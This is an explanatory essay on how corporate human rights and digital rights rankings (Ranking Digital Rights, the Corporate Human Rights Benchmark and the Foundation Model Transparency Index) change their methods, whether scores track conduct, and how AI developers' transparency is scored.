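Vodafone lost 13 points between 2019 and 2026, ten of them in the one edition that changed the questions. In that edition, Google lost more than 13 points and Facebook more than 11. Ranking Digital Rights (2021) attributed both falls to a lack of evidence that these companies, and almost all the others, properly oversaw their targeted advertising and algorithms.

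In an invented example, the old method has 30 indicators, and the new one keeps them all and adds ten on advertising and algorithms. Companies A and B change nothing between the two editions. Company C improves by four points on the old indicators.

| | Old total | Score on the 30 shared indicators in the new edition | Score on the 10 new indicators | New total | Change in total | Change on shared indicators |
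|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | 50 | 50 | 10 | 40 | −10 | 0 |
| Company B | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Company C | 50 | 54 | 10 | 43 | −7 | +4 |

Company A's new total is (30 × 50 + 10 × 10) ÷ 40 = 40. This is ten points lower than before, although its policies have not changed, and it still scores 50 on the shared indicators alone. Company C's total drops seven points even though the company improved.

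For a company that changes nothing, the effect of adding indicators is:

change in total = share of new indicators × (score on new indicators − score on old indicators)

When nearly every company does badly on a new subject, those with the highest old scores lose the most points. A 40-point gap between companies A and B shrinks to 30, though neither has changed what it does. Ranking Digital Rights' results fit this pattern. The biggest declines were among earlier high scorers, including Google, Microsoft, AT&T and Vodafone, while Baidu, Axiata and Etisalat, which started with much lower scores, gained points. Twitter was an exception. It disclosed more than its competitors on some of the new subjects and ranked first among platforms with 53 points.

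To find out which companies had really changed, RDR removed all new and revised indicators and elements from the 2020 results and compared the rest with the 2019 answers, a calculation much like the one in the last column of the table. Ranking Digital Rights' *How did companies scores change from 2019 to 2020?* reports that 22 of the 24 companies in both editions improved on this basis, including Vodafone, which gained 0.74 points. Only Google and AT&T declined, so Google's large fall was partly due to changes it had made itself. For example, it had begun to require a government ID from some people who wanted a developer account for its app store, which made it harder for activists and journalists to stay anonymous.

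In May 2021, the digital rights group Access Now wrote to Vodafone's chief executive that the company's score had risen by 0.74 percent on comparable indicators (RDR counts this in points). The letter did not mention the ten-point fall in the total score (Access Now, 2021). This was fair, because Vodafone had improved some of its disclosures, notably on security audits. But the letter's one recommendation was that Vodafone should explain more clearly why it collects, shares and infers information about its users. The comparable figure left out inference, which means working out facts about people from other data, because RDR added an indicator for it in 2020.

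Vodafone's managers needed the comparable figure to judge what they had done since the last edition, and the new total to see how much they still had to do, including on subjects that nobody had scored before.

### When the company is the one that changed

A company's score can fall because of something the company did as well as because the method changed. Vodafone's membership of the Global Network Initiative (GNI), a voluntary body on free expression and privacy, affected its results in both ways at different times.

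Members of the Global Network Initiative (GNI) undergo an independent assessment every two years of how they put its principles into practice. Vodafone's *Global Network Initiative (GNI) assessment* describes how the company began preparing for its first one in August 2018. A team of senior experts gathered evidence and took part in interviews, and an outside assessor then reviewed the company's processes.

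Until 2019, GNI members automatically received full credit on RDR's indicator G5, which covers engagement with people affected by a company's policies. RDR ended this in 2020 because GNI focuses mainly on government demands and RDR now wanted engagement on more issues. RDR noted GNI's narrower focus in its 2020 assessment of Vodafone, which was still a member, so Vodafone presumably lost credit on G5 because of the new rule alone. One indicator is worth at most about two points of the total score.

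Vodafone had left GNI by the 2026 edition, so this time it lost credit because of its own decision. RDR reported that the departure weakened Vodafone's results on G5 and on due diligence about government laws and regulations, a subject GNI's assessments cover. The size of the effect on Vodafone's governance score is uncertain. RDR gives the company 62 percent for governance in 2026 and calls this a three-point drop since 2022, but RDR's 2022 page for the company shows 68 percent. RDR may have re-evaluated some of the 2022 answers, as it did for Telefónica.

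Vodafone might still examine how each country's laws affect its customers' rights as carefully as before, but it no longer has to let GNI's assessors check. The public therefore has less reason to rely on those examinations, and Vodafone is less accountable even if nothing inside the company has changed.

Other changes at Vodafone make it more likely that the decline was real. It no longer gave the legal basis on which it may comply with government censorship demands, and it stopped illustrating its policy with examples. Its policy on data breaches, which had been the only comprehensive one in the index, was out of date and no longer included an explicit promise to notify the authorities without undue delay. Vodafone also improved in some ways, such as by letting customers opt out of targeted advertising.

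A reader can tell whether a score changed because of the method or the company's policy by comparing the element's wording in both editions and then comparing the company's documents. The method caused the difference if the wording changed but the documents didn't, while the policy caused it if the company removed a promise and the wording stayed the same.

RDR used the same indicators for platforms in 2022 as in 2020, but it added some services and removed others, which moved companies' scores. RDR's *How did digital platforms scores change since last year?* corrects for this before comparing the two editions. After that correction, 13 of the 14 platforms improved and Google declined by 0.48 points. Part of Google's decline came from a blog post that described its encryption policy for Gmail and Google Drive. RDR had given credit for the post in 2020 but considered it out of date by 2022,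 and Google had never turned it into a formal policy. RDR hadn't changed the question, and its explanation doesn't suggest that Google had changed its encryption.

Mergers cause similar problems. RDR's 2020 assessment of Vodafone covered Vodafone UK as the operating company. Vodafone UK merged with Three UK in 2025 to form VodafoneThree, which the 2026 assessment covered instead. Part of any difference between the two scores may come from the merger rather than from a decision about users' rights.

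### How often has CHRB changed its method?

CHRB published its original method in 2016 and used it, with yearly updates, for its first rankings. It then changed what it scored three times:

| Edition | What CHRB scored | Scale of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 to 2019 | The original method, with updates | 100 |
| 2020 | Only the 13 core indicators, for sectors it had scored before | 26 |
| 2022 and 2023 | The method revised in 2021 | 100 |
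| 2026 | A shortened form of the method revised in 2024 | 100 |

The 2020 cut to a core set of 13 indicators was a response to the COVID-19 pandemic, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Corporate Human Rights Benchmark UNGP Score*. Converting a 2020 score out of 26 into a percentage doesn't make it comparable with a 2019 total, because the core set leaves out two of the themes in the full method. It would be fairer to compare the 2020 score with 2019 results on the same 13 indicators, if their wording had not changed.

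WBA published the next revision on 30 September 2021, after desk research and two phases of consultation. Camille Le Pors, the benchmark's lead, gives three aims in WBA's *Introducing our revised methodology for the Corporate Human Rights Benchmark*: to learn from four years of use, to keep up with newer standards, and to bring CHRB closer to WBA's other benchmarks. Researchers first applied the revision in 2022 to car makers, electronics manufacturers, and food and agriculture companies, then in 2023 to clothing and extractives companies.

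In 2024 WBA dropped CHRB's two-level scale as part of further aligning its structure and scoring with WBA's other benchmarks. That change alone could raise or lower a company's score on an indicator by 25 percentage points, as in the example of the two invented clothing companies.

Each sector appears to have had only one assessment under the 2021 method before WBA replaced it. A clothing company that CHRB scored in 2019, 2020, 2023 and 2026 would have four total scores, and no two consecutive scores would be based on the same method.

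*The Methodology for the 2026 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark* (2024), from the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA), comes with a spreadsheet that lists all the latest changes. But neither this announcement nor the one from 2021 includes a rule about which scores readers may compare across editions. WBA describes the benchmark as a "comparative snapshot year-on-year" of large companies. That description most safely supports comparing companies within one edition, preferably within one industry.

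CHRB's publishers do compare editions. They were right to restate the 2017 average to account for a known change in the rules. The gains they reported for 2026, such as the 16 points for car makers, probably include some real progress, but outsiders can't separate it from the effects of the new scale and the shorter list unless older results are rescored under the new rules. Comparing figures on a single practice is safer if the question has stayed the same. That may be true of the rise in the share of companies whose boards review their human rights strategy.

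### Stable or relevant?

A rater could avoid all these breaks by never changing its questions. If RDR had kept its original questions, Google and Vodafone would have kept most of their old scores, and a reader in 2021 would have seen steady progress across the industry. But the index would have covered little of how platforms target advertisements or choose what people see, which by then were two of the main concerns about platforms.

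*The politics of internet freedom rankings* (Lokot and Wijermars, 2023) argues that rankings and indexes help define the issue they claim to measure. If a well-known index of digital rights left out algorithms for ten years, companies and investors might conclude that algorithms had little to do with digital rights. This is a strong reason to update the questions, but doing so gives considerable influence to the people who choose the new ones.

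Scores are supposed to motivate companies, which is a reason to keep the method stable. A manager who persuades colleagues to publish a better policy, and then has to tell the board that the company's score fell ten points because the method changed, may find it harder to persuade them again. Frequent changes also make it easier for a company to blame a bad result on the method. Investors need at least two results that measure the same thing to tell whether a company is improving.

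On balance, RDR was right to accept the break in comparability in 2020. It made one large revision, explained it, published the change in scores on comparable indicators next to the new totals, and kept the new list of indicators for later editions. CHRB also had good reasons for its changes, especially the pandemic, but they came so close together that there was no stable period between them.

However, RDR admits that its larger list of 58 indicators is hard for new researchers to learn and that its way of calculating final scores isn't always intuitive. Other organisations have used its standards to assess more than 200 companies in 46 countries, often adapting the standards to local needs, and RDR hasn't yet worked out how to combine their results. Some indicators don't suit small firms well, since a firm without a board of directors can't show that its board oversees privacy.

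Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) also publishes its index less often than it used to. Editions came out in 2017, 2018 and 2019, and the 2020 edition followed in early 2021. RDR says its 2026 telecommunications edition was the first since 2022. The length of the list of indicators is probably one reason, and the uncertain funding of such projects another. The longer gaps weaken the comparisons that the stable indicators were meant to allow, because a company can drop a policy soon after one edition and restore it before the next without affecting its score. RDR is also working on another broad revision of its method, so the series that began in 2020 may not last much longer.

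## Do high scores go with better conduct, and do rankings change companies?

There is very little evidence on whether companies with high RDR or CHRB scores treat people better. There is more evidence on whether ratings change companies, and some of it is encouraging, but the best of it is about pollution. The two questions are separate because a ranking could identify the best-behaved companies without influencing any of them, or push companies to improve while measuring their conduct badly.

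### High scorers face allegations too

For the 2020 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark, the World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) found 225 allegations of serious abuses between 2017 and 2019, against 104 of the 229 companies it scored. The most common allegations were of forced labour, child labour, and safety breaches that had killed or injured people. Companies engaged in dialogue in less than a third of the cases and provided a remedy that satisfied the victims in only 4 percent.

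WBA, which mainly scores commitments and systems, acknowledged that companies with good scores on commitments and due diligence were "not exempt" from such allegations, and it asked what was missing between their systems and their practices. But this only means that a good score does not guarantee that a company will avoid allegations. It would be true if 30 percent of high scorers and 60 percent of low scorers faced an allegation, or if those figures were reversed.

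Comparing those two rates would be a start, but it could easily mislead. An oil company that operates near an armed conflict has more opportunity to do harm than one that drills only in Norway, and more reason to write a detailed human rights policy. These invented figures show what could happen:

| Where the companies work | High scorers with an allegation | Low scorers with an allegation |
|---|---|---|
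| Dangerous countries | 40 of 80 (50%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Safer countries | 1 of 20 (5%) | 8 of 80 (10%) |
| All | 41 of 100 (41%) | 22 of 100 (22%) |

In each kind of country, high scorers do better. Overall they look almost twice as bad, because most of them work in dangerous places. A fair test would have to compare companies with similar exposure. It would also have to leave CHRB's allegations theme out of the score, since that theme makes the total depend on the allegations themselves. (In one version of the rules, which appears in WikiRate's *CHRB E.1. Public response to human rights violation incident*, an allegation also caps what a company can score.)

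Nobody appears to have published a study that tests whether CHRB or RDR scores predict allegations, fines or lawsuits, though the data for such a test seem to exist. RepRisk, which supplies CHRB with incident reports, has given it a three-year history of severe incidents for the companies in the benchmark. In the World Benchmarking Alliance's *Human rights risks and the need for an outside-in perspective*, RepRisk sorts incidents by industry and location, but not by score. *Value enhancing drivers of corporate governance in improving HRDD* (Torelli et al., 2024) uses CHRB data on 509 listed companies, but it examines whether the way a company is governed affects its due diligence.

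In WBA's 2022 benchmark, companies with higher scores for making directors and managers responsible for human rights also had higher due diligence scores, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *2022 Corporate Human Rights Benchmark shows some progress* (2022). Both scores come from company documents, so the correlation may only mean that companies that publish a lot about one subject also publish a lot about the other, not that they behave better.

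### Policies and abuses in the oil industry

The closest available study uses scores from a different rater, Sustainalytics, which rates companies for investors. *Human Rights in the Oil and Gas Industry* (Olsen, Rehbein and colleagues, 2021) compared the policies of 121 companies with reports of killings, torture, disappearances and illegal detention in developing countries from 2010 to 2013. Sustainalytics had classed each policy as strong or weak. For example, a strong policy had to cover contractors in high-risk countries and require the company to check the human rights record of public security forces before using them to guard its sites. The abuse reports came mainly from the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, which CHRB also uses.

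The researchers allowed for company size, press freedom and the risks in the countries where each company worked. A strong policy made no clear difference by itself, and companies with longer-standing policies were about 8 percent more likely to commit an abuse. But among companies with long-standing policies, those with strong ones did better than those with weak ones. The researchers conclude that a high-quality policy reduces abuse if it lasts.

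This conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The result is statistically significant only at p < 0.10, not the usual p < 0.05. Taken literally, the estimates imply that a strong policy five years old goes with about 70 percent lower odds of abuse than a weak one of the same age, but still with higher odds than no policy. This is probably because companies in the most dangerous places, or with a scandal behind them, wrote policies first. The study's summary figures also imply that only 26 of its 397 company-years (one company in one year) included an abuse of this severity.

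The study has a firmer result for companies that combined a long-standing policy with "preparedness", its term for a mix of community programmes, board oversight and membership of international initiatives. These companies were about 14 percent less likely to commit an abuse. CHRB scores some of the same things, so a company that does well across the whole benchmark may deserve more confidence than one with only a good policy. But the researchers didn't test that, and their data end four years before the first CHRB ranking.

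Olsen and colleagues also distinguish between policies that a company never puts into practice and policies that it carries out faithfully without achieving their purpose. For example, an oil company could train all its guards when the people doing the killing are soldiers sent by the government. Raters can look for unimplemented policies by asking for evidence of training or audits, but they need information about outcomes to detect policies that don't work.

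Critics were complaining about the lack of such information when CHRB published its first ranking. *Putting the "S" in ESG* (O'Connor and Labowitz, 2017) examined 12 leading frameworks for assessing companies' social performance. According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2017), which published the study, 92 percent of the measures covered governance structures without evaluating whether they were effective. O'Connor and Labowitz thought that raters measured what was convenient. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Report Reveals Gaps in Social Performance Metrics Needed By Investors*, they recommended measuring effects on workers and communities and using more varied data sources.

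De Felice (2015), in *Challenges and opportunities in the production of business and human rights indicators*, describes normative, methodological, practical and political obstacles to producing indicators that measure what they claim to. For example, counts of worker complaints are hard to interpret because a factory with no complaints may treat its workers well or may have frightened them into silence.

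### Vodafone's breach policy and its German fines

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) rated Vodafone's policy on handling data breaches the best in its index for four consecutive editions. In March 2025, Germany's federal data protection authority fined Vodafone's German subsidiary €45 million.

The authority, BfDI (2025), imposed €15 million of this because Vodafone GmbH had not adequately checked and monitored the partner agencies that sell its contracts. Some agency employees had invented contracts or altered existing ones at customers' expense. The other €30 million was for weak authentication when customers used the online portal together with the telephone hotline. Outsiders could access eSIM profiles, the digital equivalent of SIM cards. Anyone who takes over a customer's eSIM may be able to receive that person's calls and security codes.

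RDR's assessment of Vodafone's policy and the German regulator's finding of poor controls could both be correct. RDR's indicator covers what a company says it will do after a breach, such as notifying the authorities and the people affected, while the regulator punished failures to prevent misuse. RDR also scored Vodafone's British operating company, not the German one.

Customers' protection then seems to have improved while Vodafone's disclosure on breaches got worse. According to BfDI, Vodafone GmbH improved or replaced its systems, changed how it selects and audits agencies, and dropped partners that had committed fraud, though the authority still planned to check how well this worked. RDR's 2026 assessment also found better security policies, but Vodafone lost credit for its breach policy because it had let the policy go out of date.

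One case like this shows that a company can score well and still behave poorly, but it doesn't show how often that happens. Someone looking for a gap between scores and conduct would naturally pick a company with a top score and a large fine. Finding out whether the gap is typical would also require examining the telecommunications companies with poor breach policies, including any that no regulator has investigated.

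Fines are also an imperfect measure of conduct. *German Federal SA* (European Data Protection Board, 2025) reports that the investigation of Vodafone began with information from outside the company. The German commissioner said that Vodafone then cooperated fully and disclosed facts that incriminated it. A more secretive company might have received a smaller fine, or none.

Some evidence on privacy, however, links high scores with better conduct. Osano, a company that sells privacy software, scored 11,000 websites on 163 factors. Companies with the lowest scores had lost 600 percent more records in data breaches than those with the highest, according to TechRepublic, a technology news site. Osano had a commercial interest in this result, and its scores reflected practices such as sharing data with third parties, not only disclosure. Only 2.77 percent of the companies had reported a breach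 in 15 years, and a few very large breaches could account for much of the difference.

It is also risky to infer good conduct in one area from a good score in another. WBA found almost no correlation between human rights scores and climate scores among the 30 car makers in its 2020 edition.

### Do companies respond to ratings?

Researchers can study the influence of environmental ratings more easily because they can measure pollution separately from what a company writes about it. In *How firms respond to being rated* (2010), Chatterji and Toffel examined ratings that investors use to choose or avoid companies. They expected companies to respond most strongly to poor ratings, especially if they could improve cheaply or stood to gain most. Poorly rated companies tended to reduce their toxic emissions more than companies with good ratings or none, according to the Chicago Booth Review's *One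 way to tame polluters* (2015).

The comparison with unrated companies makes this much better evidence than a rise in scores alone, because a new law or cleaner technology would probably have affected them too. It is still imperfect, because companies with poor ratings probably polluted more to begin with and so had more cheap ways to cut pollution, whether or not anyone rated them.

Ratings may also affect unrated companies. Sharkey and Bromley, in *Can ratings have indirect effects*, studied how a company's pollution changed when raters covered more of its peers. It often fell, but the result depended on whether the company itself had a rating, how good that rating was, and often on competition and regulation in its industry. If unrated companies respond too, comparing them with rated ones will understate the effect of ratings.

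It is unclear how much of this applies to human rights. A chemical plant can install a filter and measure its emissions. To improve its human rights record, a clothing company would have to change conditions at hundreds of suppliers, but it can raise its CHRB score without doing so.

### What the indices' own records show

Most of the worst performers in CHRB's 2019 edition did not respond as the pollution studies would suggest. In March 2020, 176 investors with over $4.5 trillion under management wrote to the 95 companies that had scored zero on due diligence. In that year's edition, 79 of those companies still scored zero. They had only a few months to respond, during a pandemic, so this may understate the letter's eventual effect. But the 16 that improved are weak evidence that the letter worked, because companies at zero could not score lower and some would probably have improved without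 it.

In 2019, companies new to CHRB had an average score only a little over half that of the companies it had scored since 2017. Car makers, which were added in 2020, averaged only 12 percent, almost ten years after the UN approved the Guiding Principles. If a general trend were raising scores at all large companies, the newcomers should have started higher. This rough comparison is probably the best sign in CHRB's record that scoring companies leads them to publish more, although the newcomers came from partly different industries and may have been weaker for other reasons.

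The World Benchmarking Alliance (2021) also reports that investors use CHRB data when they press companies for better disclosure, and that some human rights staff credit the benchmark with getting senior managers' attention. These claims are plausible, but they come from an organization with a stake in the benchmark and from employees who welcomed it.

Nine of the 12 telecommunications companies in RDR's 2026 edition had improved since 2022, most noticeably in the lower half of the table. For the first time, all 12 disclosed some kind of human rights impact or risk assessment, though RDR found that the disclosures varied widely in quality and depth. The companies had become less open about network shutdowns and government censorship demands. Only three published any figures on government orders to block websites, internet addresses or accounts.

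Most platforms in RDR's 2025 edition improved somewhat, but the World Benchmarking Alliance described the overall picture as stagnation. Microsoft, the new leader, only matched its 2022 score.

X's score fell by a record amount after Elon Musk bought the company, took it private and eliminated its human rights team. RDR had last assessed it just before the purchase. X published no transparency reports for two years and, according to Global Voices' *A decade of digital rights*, removed old ones going back to 2011. In this case the score and the company's conduct probably did worsen together, since a company without a human rights team is likely to be worse at protecting its users' rights.

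X's years at the top of the index did not prevent this, and a private company has no public shareholders to question its directors. ByteDance, the other private company in that edition, also scored poorly on governance. Two companies are too few to show a pattern, but rankings may well have less influence on private companies than on listed ones.

### Why rising scores don't prove influence

New laws can raise scores. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent improved the most of all the platforms between 2022 and 2025, which WBA attributes to the Chinese government's crackdown on the technology sector and pressure from international investors. RDR's index may have given those investors questions to ask the companies, but its influence is hard to separate from the government's. All three companies still published nothing about government demands to remove content or hand over user data.

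Average scores also change partly because of which companies are included. For example, RDR removed Yahoo from its platform index, and WBA favored stronger companies when selecting companies for its 2026 ranking.

A company can also tailor what it publishes to the index. Suppose three clothing companies each publish the same new sentence about interviewing workers to identify risks in their supply chains. The first has just started the interviews. The second has held them for years but never mentioned them, so its sentence gives the public true and useful information. The third only sends managers to its suppliers once a year with a questionnaire, which a consultant has described as interviewing workers to game the score. All three could gain the same credit, although only the first has done anything new for workers.

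Raters can't easily tell these companies apart from a document, but they can look at which scores rise. CHRB's largest gains in 2020 were on public commitments and on complaints channels for people outside the company, and its smallest were on due diligence. In 2022, companies that improved on due diligence did so on the initial steps and not on tracking or communicating what they had done, according to the World Benchmarking Alliance. In 2020, 66 percent of companies had committed themselves to engaging with people affected by their business, but 71 percent of those assessed in 2022 scored zero on doing so regularly. (The two editions covered different sets of companies.)

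One would expect this both from companies writing policies to score well on the index, since commitments are easy to make, and from companies sincerely starting with commitments. The two should become distinguishable over several editions, as the sincere companies go on to report results. RDR's 2026 findings are not encouraging here, because more telecommunications companies described their assessments while openness about government demands declined.

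### Is disclosure a first step?

The raters reply to these criticisms that companies have to publish something before anyone can hold them to it. In explaining its data on WikiRate, CHRB describes showing respect for human rights as part of being accountable, particularly to the people a company may affect.

Because Vodafone had once published its breach policy and X its old reports, outsiders could see that the policy had lapsed and the reports had gone. A promise a company makes only in private can disappear without anyone noticing. Published figures are especially useful, since a journalist or regulator can compare them with other sources.

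But disclosure only helps if someone uses it and can act on what they find. In Vodafone's case a regulator had to investigate, and it could demand evidence and impose fines. The investors who wrote to the 95 companies had CHRB's findings and a great deal of money behind them, but most of the companies still didn't change. WBA itself responded to that result in 2020 by calling for regulation.

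## How did this kind of scoring reach AI developers?

Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) drafted standards for generative AI in 2023 but probably never published the scorecard it planned to base on them. Researchers at Stanford University and elsewhere finished an index of AI developers that year. They cited RDR's as an example of this type of index, wrote their own questions and scored each answer yes or no. The average score has since risen from 37 to 58 out of 100 and then fallen to about 40. Changes in the method account for much of both the rise and the fall.

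### RDR's unfinished scorecard

In June 2023, Ranking Digital Rights (RDR) published *Preliminary Standards for Generative AI* (2023), a set of general statements about what companies should disclose. It then turned them into 17 draft indicators and asked for comments in its *Call for Feedback* (2023). The indicators covered subjects such as bias, outside audits, remedy, and consent from people whose data trained the model. Each element of an indicator would earn full, partial or no credit, and RDR planned to combine the results with some of its 58 existing indicators.

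The draft covered services that generate text or still images for the public, such as ChatGPT. It did not directly cover foundation models, the large general-purpose models that these services run on. But a company that built a chatbot on another firm's model would have to explain how it had checked that model.

RDR wanted standards that an ambitious company could meet within two years, and it lowered one of them for this reason. Its main index expects companies to get opt-in consent before using people's information to train algorithms. RDR thought this was probably impossible for most foundation models, because developers had trained them on huge amounts of text from the public web. Under the draft, a company using such a model could still get full credit on that element if the model's developer clearly explained why it had been unable to seek consent.

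RDR promised the scorecard for autumn 2023. In April 2025, Civic Tech Field Guide's *Generative AI Accountability Indicators (GAIA)* (2025) still listed it as coming "soon". In April 2026, RDR announced a generative AI programme to examine "transparency, power, and partnerships" among suppliers, but did not mention a finished scorecard. RDR's move to a new host in January 2024 may have contributed to the delay, but RDR does not seem to have given a reason for it.

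The World Benchmarking Alliance (WBA) took a smaller step by including an indicator on ethical AI in its separate Digital Inclusion Benchmark. The benchmark sets out what WBA expects of technology companies on human rights and the UN's development goals, according to WBA's *Augmenting Ethical AI* (2023). Of 200 digital companies, 24 met WBA's expectations for AI governance. That suggests such governance is rare across the industry, but a single indicator gives readers little information about the few companies that build the most capable models.

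### A hundred yes-or-no questions

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) scored ten developers on 100 indicators. Of these, 32 cover what goes into a model, such as data, labour and computing power. Another 33 cover the model itself, including its size, capabilities, risks and safeguards, and 35 cover how people get and use it. The researchers scored each developer on its flagship model, which for OpenAI was GPT-4.

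Each indicator is worth one point, so anyone can check the total by counting the points earned. As with RDR, a subject's weight depends on how many indicators it gets. The 2023 list had ten indicators on data and one on whether users can get redress for harm.

To earn a point, a developer has to state the information explicitly or link to it, and text that is too vague earns nothing. A developer generally gets the point even if it states that it does not do something, such as collect feedback from users. The index's scores therefore depend more on openness than RDR's do, since some RDR elements give credit only for better conduct.

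Bommasani and colleagues chose yes-or-no scoring because a narrow criterion leaves less room for personal judgement. They accept that this scoring loses detail. A developer that discloses nine tenths of what an indicator covers may get the same zero as one that discloses nothing, whereas RDR could give the first developer half credit.

### What did the researchers take from RDR?

Bommasani and colleagues describe indexes as a standard method in the social sciences but uncommon in AI. Their examples are the UN's Human Development Index, which ranks countries, and RDR's 2020 index, which ranks companies. They also mention RDR's planned scorecard for services that use foundation models. In its own draft, RDR referred readers to an earlier Stanford study of how well ten models complied with the draft EU AI Act. So each team knew of the other's work, and they had roughly divided the field, with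 RDR covering services and the Stanford team covering models.

The Stanford paper acknowledges borrowing the general form, in which many small questions add up to a score for each company. It credits its choice of indicators mainly to research on AI, including proposals for standard documentation of datasets and models, and to the reporting practices of social media companies.

The procedures also resemble RDR's. Two researchers score each answer, only public information counts, there is a cutoff date, and companies see their results before publication. The passages describing these steps don't attribute them to RDR, so they may not have been borrowed from it.

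### Outside testing under both methods

Both raters ask about outside testing of a model. The current index, described in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), has an indicator for whether a developer discloses the parties it contracted to evaluate the model's risks. RDR's draft has an element on whether a company undergoes independent audits of its model. For full credit, the audits must cover privacy, expression, access to information, discrimination, bias, security and automated enforcement of policies. Covering one of these earns partial credit. Outside red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, counts as an audit.

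The statements and the security firm in this table are invented:

| Statement | Transparency index | RDR's draft element |
|---|---|---|
| "Independent experts test our models for safety." | 0 out of 1 | No credit |
| "We paid Halden Security to test this model for security flaws." | 1 | Partial |
| "An independent auditor assessed this model on privacy, expression, access to information, discrimination, bias, security and automated enforcement." | 0 | Full |
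| "No outside party has assessed this model's risks." | Probably 1 | No credit |

The index scores follow the indicator's short definition, and the full scoring notes may add conditions. The last row also assumes that the 2023 rule about developers openly stating that they don't do something still applies.

The index gives credit for naming the tester, so that readers can check whether the tester is competent and independent. RDR gives credit for the breadth of the test. A company that wrote the third sentence could get full marks from both by adding the auditor's name. But the last sentence would probably get full marks from the index, even though it describes a worse practice than any of the others. In 2025, AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI disclosed the outside parties they had contracted, and the other eight developers did not.

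The two raters differ more on remedy. RDR's draft has five elements on remedy for a company that uses its own model, including how long complaints take and how many the company received. The index had one point for redress in 2023, which no developer got, and its 2025 list has no indicator that mentions redress or appeals.

### How do the researchers settle disagreements?

Two members of the team score every indicator for every developer independently, then discuss any differences until they agree. In 2023 they gave the same score 85.2 percent of the time. With only two possible answers, many matches happen by chance, so Bommasani and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this:

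kappa = (actual agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The scorers' chance-corrected agreement was 0.67. This implies that chance alone would have produced about 55 percent agreement, and that the scorers closed two thirds of the gap between that and perfect agreement. In 2025 raw agreement rose to 89.4 percent, with 138 disagreements in 1,300 decisions.

Developers can then contest their scores. In 2023 the team sent each developer its 100 scores, with the source and reasoning for each, and allowed two weeks for a reply. All ten replied, and eight contested an average of 8.75 scores each. Those eight developers' totals rose by an average of 1.25 points, a net gain of ten points from 70 contested scores, so roughly one objection in seven succeeded. The team publishes the sources and reasoning behind its scores, so readers can judge whether it accepted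 objections too easily.

Company responses mattered far more in 2025. Developers clarified, corrected or added to what they disclosed on an average of 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of its final value. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Some of what they added was presumably new information, which the public gained too. But, as with CHRB's draft reviews, this stage probably also somewhat inflates the scores of companies that respond, compared with those that don't.

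The researchers also disclose ties to the industry and its regulation. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the scores, and Bommasani reviewed his contributions. Bommasani co-wrote the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which several of the scored developers have signed.

### From searches to company reports

| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
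|---|---|---|---|
| Developers scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Who gathered the evidence | The researchers | The developers | Seven developers, and the researchers for the other six |
| Indicators | Original 100 | Same 100 | Revised 100 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 40.69 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |

For the first edition, the researchers searched for what developers had published by 15 September 2023. For the second, they asked 19 developers to write reports addressing each indicator, and 14 did so, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024). Developers could include facts they had never released, and the reports were made public. The index therefore still relied on public information, but it now also prompted developers to release some of that information.

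On average, each developer published new information on 16.6 indicators. This information accounted for about half the points scored by AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer. Several developers revealed for the first time how much computation they used to train their models. Others explained how they enforce their usage policies, or clarified that they had not used human labour to create training data.

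This response took only six months and was much better than the one investors got from companies that scored zero on CHRB's due diligence indicators. However, a developer can fill in a report with facts it already has, while a clothing company with no due diligence process has to build one first. The 2024 result is good evidence that developers will answer detailed questions when researchers ask, but it doesn't show that they changed how they build models.

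The share of contacted developers that agreed to write reports then fell from 74 percent in 2024 to 30 percent in 2025, when seven of 23 agreed. One company that declined did not consider itself an AI developer, another thought this kind of transparency unsuitable for firms that sell to businesses, and a third was too busy. The researchers wrote reports for six companies they considered too important to leave out, including Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek. The remaining ten got no score, including Microsoft, which had submitted a report in 2024. RDR and CHRB do not let companies avoid a score by declining to take part.

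For the six reports it wrote itself, the team also had an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, search for evidence. Researchers checked everything the agent returned because some of it only looked relevant. The agent missed information that people had found on an average of eight indicators per company, but it found information that people had missed on an average of 13. When a rater relies on people to search websites, "no disclosure found" may therefore often mean that the researchers overlooked a page.

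### Why did the average fall in 2025?

Stanford's institute for human-centred AI announced the new results under the title *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The average score had fallen by 17 points, but the researchers had also rewritten most of the questions and scored different companies.

Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same. Another 55 were new, and the team made the other 36 by modifying, splitting or merging old ones. Some became harder to meet. A developer used to get a point for "any clear, but potentially incomplete, description of multiple capabilities", which could be as broad as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically worked on during post-training, the later stage in which developers refine a model. Seven of the 13 developers do this.

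Other changes made points easier to get. Several indicators now cover only the five largest sources of data instead of all of them. A developer can also earn a point by stating that it lacks some information and naming who has it. That second change probably explains how Writer scored 100 percent on usage data even though no developer published detailed figures on how much people use its model.

The choice of companies lowered the average too. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the index's website, gives the four newcomers' scores as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba, and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. Without them, the average for the other nine is about 49:

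(13 × 40.69 − 32 − 26 − 14 − 14) ÷ 9 = 49.2

The newcomers therefore account for about half of the 17-point fall. The 2024 average also included five developers that the researchers did not score in 2025.

Of the nine companies in both editions, IBM and Writer improved and seven declined. Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29 and OpenAI 14, while the other four lost fewer than ten each. Since all nine were scored on the same new questions, the largest losses probably reflect something these companies did, although new questions can lower some companies' scores more than others. Mistral's score may have fallen partly because it wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025. Anthropic also stopped writing its own report, but lost only five points.

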